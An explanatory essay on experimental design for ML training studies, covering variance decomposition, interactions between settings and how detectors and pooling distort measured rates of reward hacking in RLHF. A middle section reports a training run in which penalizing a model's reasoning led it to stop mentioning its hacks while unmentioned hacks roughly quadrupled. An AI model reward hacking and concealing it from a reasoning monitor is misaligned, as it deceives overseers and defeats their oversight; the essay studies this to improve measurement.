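Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained language models on a small amount of Arabic text mixed with plentiful English. They trained one model for every combination of seven limits on how often the Arabic text could be repeated, five weight decays (a penalty on large weights) and five learning rates, then measured each model's loss on unseen Arabic text. The table gives a percentage breakdown of the variation in loss at each of three model sizes.

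| Parameters | Main effects | Interactions between two settings | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 84.1 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| 600 million | 68.9 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| 1.43 billion | 12.0 | 49.5 | 38.6 |

The remainder contains the three-way interaction and all the noise. Where it is small, as in the first two rows, both must be small compared with the effects of the settings, so single runs were enough. The third row is ambiguous. (One of the study's appendices puts the remainder below 7 percent, which is not true of this row.)

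Most of the large remainder came from five of the 25 combinations of weight decay and learning rate. Without those five, the remainder fell to about 4 percent, and the rest of the variation came mostly from interactions between two settings. Jeha and colleagues conclude that those recipes fail at particular combinations of all three settings. But training can also diverge by chance when a recipe is close to unstable, and a single run per combination can't distinguish chance divergence from a consistent failure. Retraining the worst of these models with new seeds would show whether they fail every time.

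How much of the variance each setting explains also depends on which values the grid includes. When the analysis of the largest model included only the 13 best combinations of weight decay and learning rate, the limit on repetition explained 87 percent of the variation. Adding two more combinations, both 13 to 14 percent worse than the best, reduced that share to 52 percent. A team that reports such percentages for RLHF should say how widely it varied each setting, because a few extreme values can make a setting look important or unimportant.

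### When different measures disagree

The same study shows that an interaction can change direction depending on the measure. At the largest model size, Jeha and colleagues compared training with and without English, using settings either transferred from a small model or tuned at full size. The table shows how much tuning helped.

| Measure in Arabic | Gain from tuning, Arabic only | Gain from tuning, Arabic and English | Interaction |
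|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss | 0.094 | 0.014 | −0.080 |
| Accuracy on science questions, at the checkpoint with the lowest loss | 1.2 points | 3.7 points | +2.5 points |
| Accuracy on science questions, at the best checkpoint | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | −0.1 points |

Tuning and English data are partial substitutes when judged by loss. They seem to strengthen each other in the first row of accuracies and to be independent in the second. The 2.5 points may be noise, since the models score only 31 to 41 percent on four-way multiple-choice questions and each result comes from a single model. But no change of scale could reconcile loss and accuracy in general, because loss measures how well a model predicts more text of the kind it trained on, while the questions also require knowledge that the English text supplies.

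The three usual measures in RLHF, which are proxy reward, win rate and the number of detected hacks, can diverge in the same way. Proxy reward rises during hacking. Win rates have a ceiling, so the same gain in log-odds that raises one policy's win rate from 50 to 73 percent would raise a stronger policy's only from 95 to 98 percent. The number of detected hacks depends on which hacks the detector can identify.

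#### Hacking that a model stops mentioning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms appeared 61 percent less often in that reasoning, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

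Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also measures features of the solutions themselves. Features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common during the run. If the number of hacks grew by the same proportion, hacks that the model mentioned became only about 10 percent less common, while unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. An engineer who searched the reasoning for telltale words would have seen a large improvement while hacking was getting worse.

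The run was small and not part of training any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

#### How a detector creates an interaction

A detector that finds a share s of all hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest responses reports a rate of

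f + (s − f)·h

where h is the true hack rate. If s and f are the same for every recipe, an interaction in percentage points shrinks by the factor s − f, and the detector cannot create one where none exists. If a setting changes s, it can.

Suppose weakening the KL penalty raises the true hack rate from 10 to 50 percent, whether or not the reasoning is penalized. A monitor reads the reasoning and finds every hack that the model mentions there. With Google's figures, it would find 88.8 percent of hacks when the reasoning is not penalized and 63.6 percent when it is.

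| | Strong KL penalty | Weak KL penalty | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning not penalized | 8.9 | 44.4 | +35.5 |
| Reasoning penalized | 6.4 | 31.8 | +25.4 |

The team would wrongly conclude that penalizing the reasoning reduces hacking and makes a weak KL penalty less dangerous. More runs would only make the team more confident in both conclusions.

The data mix can also affect how much hacking a detector catches. In one set of experiments by Deng and colleagues, a program counts as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the hidden tests. This strict rule avoids flagging genuine solutions that miss a few edge cases. But on a problem with yes-or-no answers, a program that memorizes the examples and otherwise returns "no" will usually pass some hidden tests, so it isn't counted as a hack. A mix with more yes-or-no problems would therefore appear to cause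 less hacking. In the experiments with overwritten tests, the count includes failed attempts and even correct solutions that come with a rigged test, so the two rates are not comparable.

Even with a perfect detector, the measured share of hacks depends on how a team combines prompts. Suppose the checking program accepts 80 percent of responses on an easy prompt, of which 5 percent are hacks, and 10 percent on a hard prompt, of which half are hacks. Pooled over both prompts, 10 percent of accepted responses are hacks. If training raises the acceptance rate to 100 percent on both prompts without changing the proportion of hacks among accepted responses on either, the pooled share rises to 27.5 percent. Li and colleagues calculate that this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points in their experiment, so they average over prompts instead of pooling.

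### Consequences for the three designs

Teams that test one change at a time often check informally for interactions by comparing the combined recipe's gain with the sum of the separate gains. This comparison is very noisy. With four changes and one run of each recipe, the difference equals the combined result minus the four single-change results plus three times the baseline result. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, this difference has a variance of (1 + 4 + 9)σ² = 14σ² and a standard error of about 3.7σ. Running the baseline three times instead of once reduces the variance to 8σ², so the baseline is the best recipe to repeat first.

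In a factorial design, every run helps estimate every interaction, so the total of 41 runs calculated earlier does not grow with the number of settings. Running each of the sixteen combinations of four settings three times, 48 runs in all, would estimate each of the six pairwise interactions with a standard error of about 0.09. Testing six interactions raises the risk of false alarms. If none exists and the team tests each at the 5 percent level, it has about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one anyway.

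In a sequential design, a team can use the first batch to find out which combinations are noisy and repeat those. It should not count the results that prompted a follow-up as confirmation, because the largest observed effect tends to be one that chance has exaggerated. Repeated checking also makes false positives more likely. If there is no interaction, a team that tests for one after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the result is significant at the 5 percent level, will still find one about 14 percent of the time.

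In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) varied four aspects of how GPT-5 received images of tissue, and first tested the 72 combinations on only 20 slides from each of five datasets. They treated the results with appropriate caution. They considered the patterns specific to one dataset "vulnerable to noise mining" and carried forward only the largest effect that was consistent across datasets, which came from showing the model all the image patches together instead of one at a time. On the full set of 934 questions, this change improved the score on all five datasets, by 2 to 12.5 points.

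They then crossed the three remaining factors again on the full set instead of relying on the interactions from the first batch. Large patches at low magnification worked best for identifying organs and cancer types, while higher magnification and somewhat smaller patches worked better for grading prostate cancer. Repeating the screening experiment at full scale was practical because it needed no training. In RLHF, changing the evaluation temperature and regrading saved responses with a better detector are practical for the same reason.
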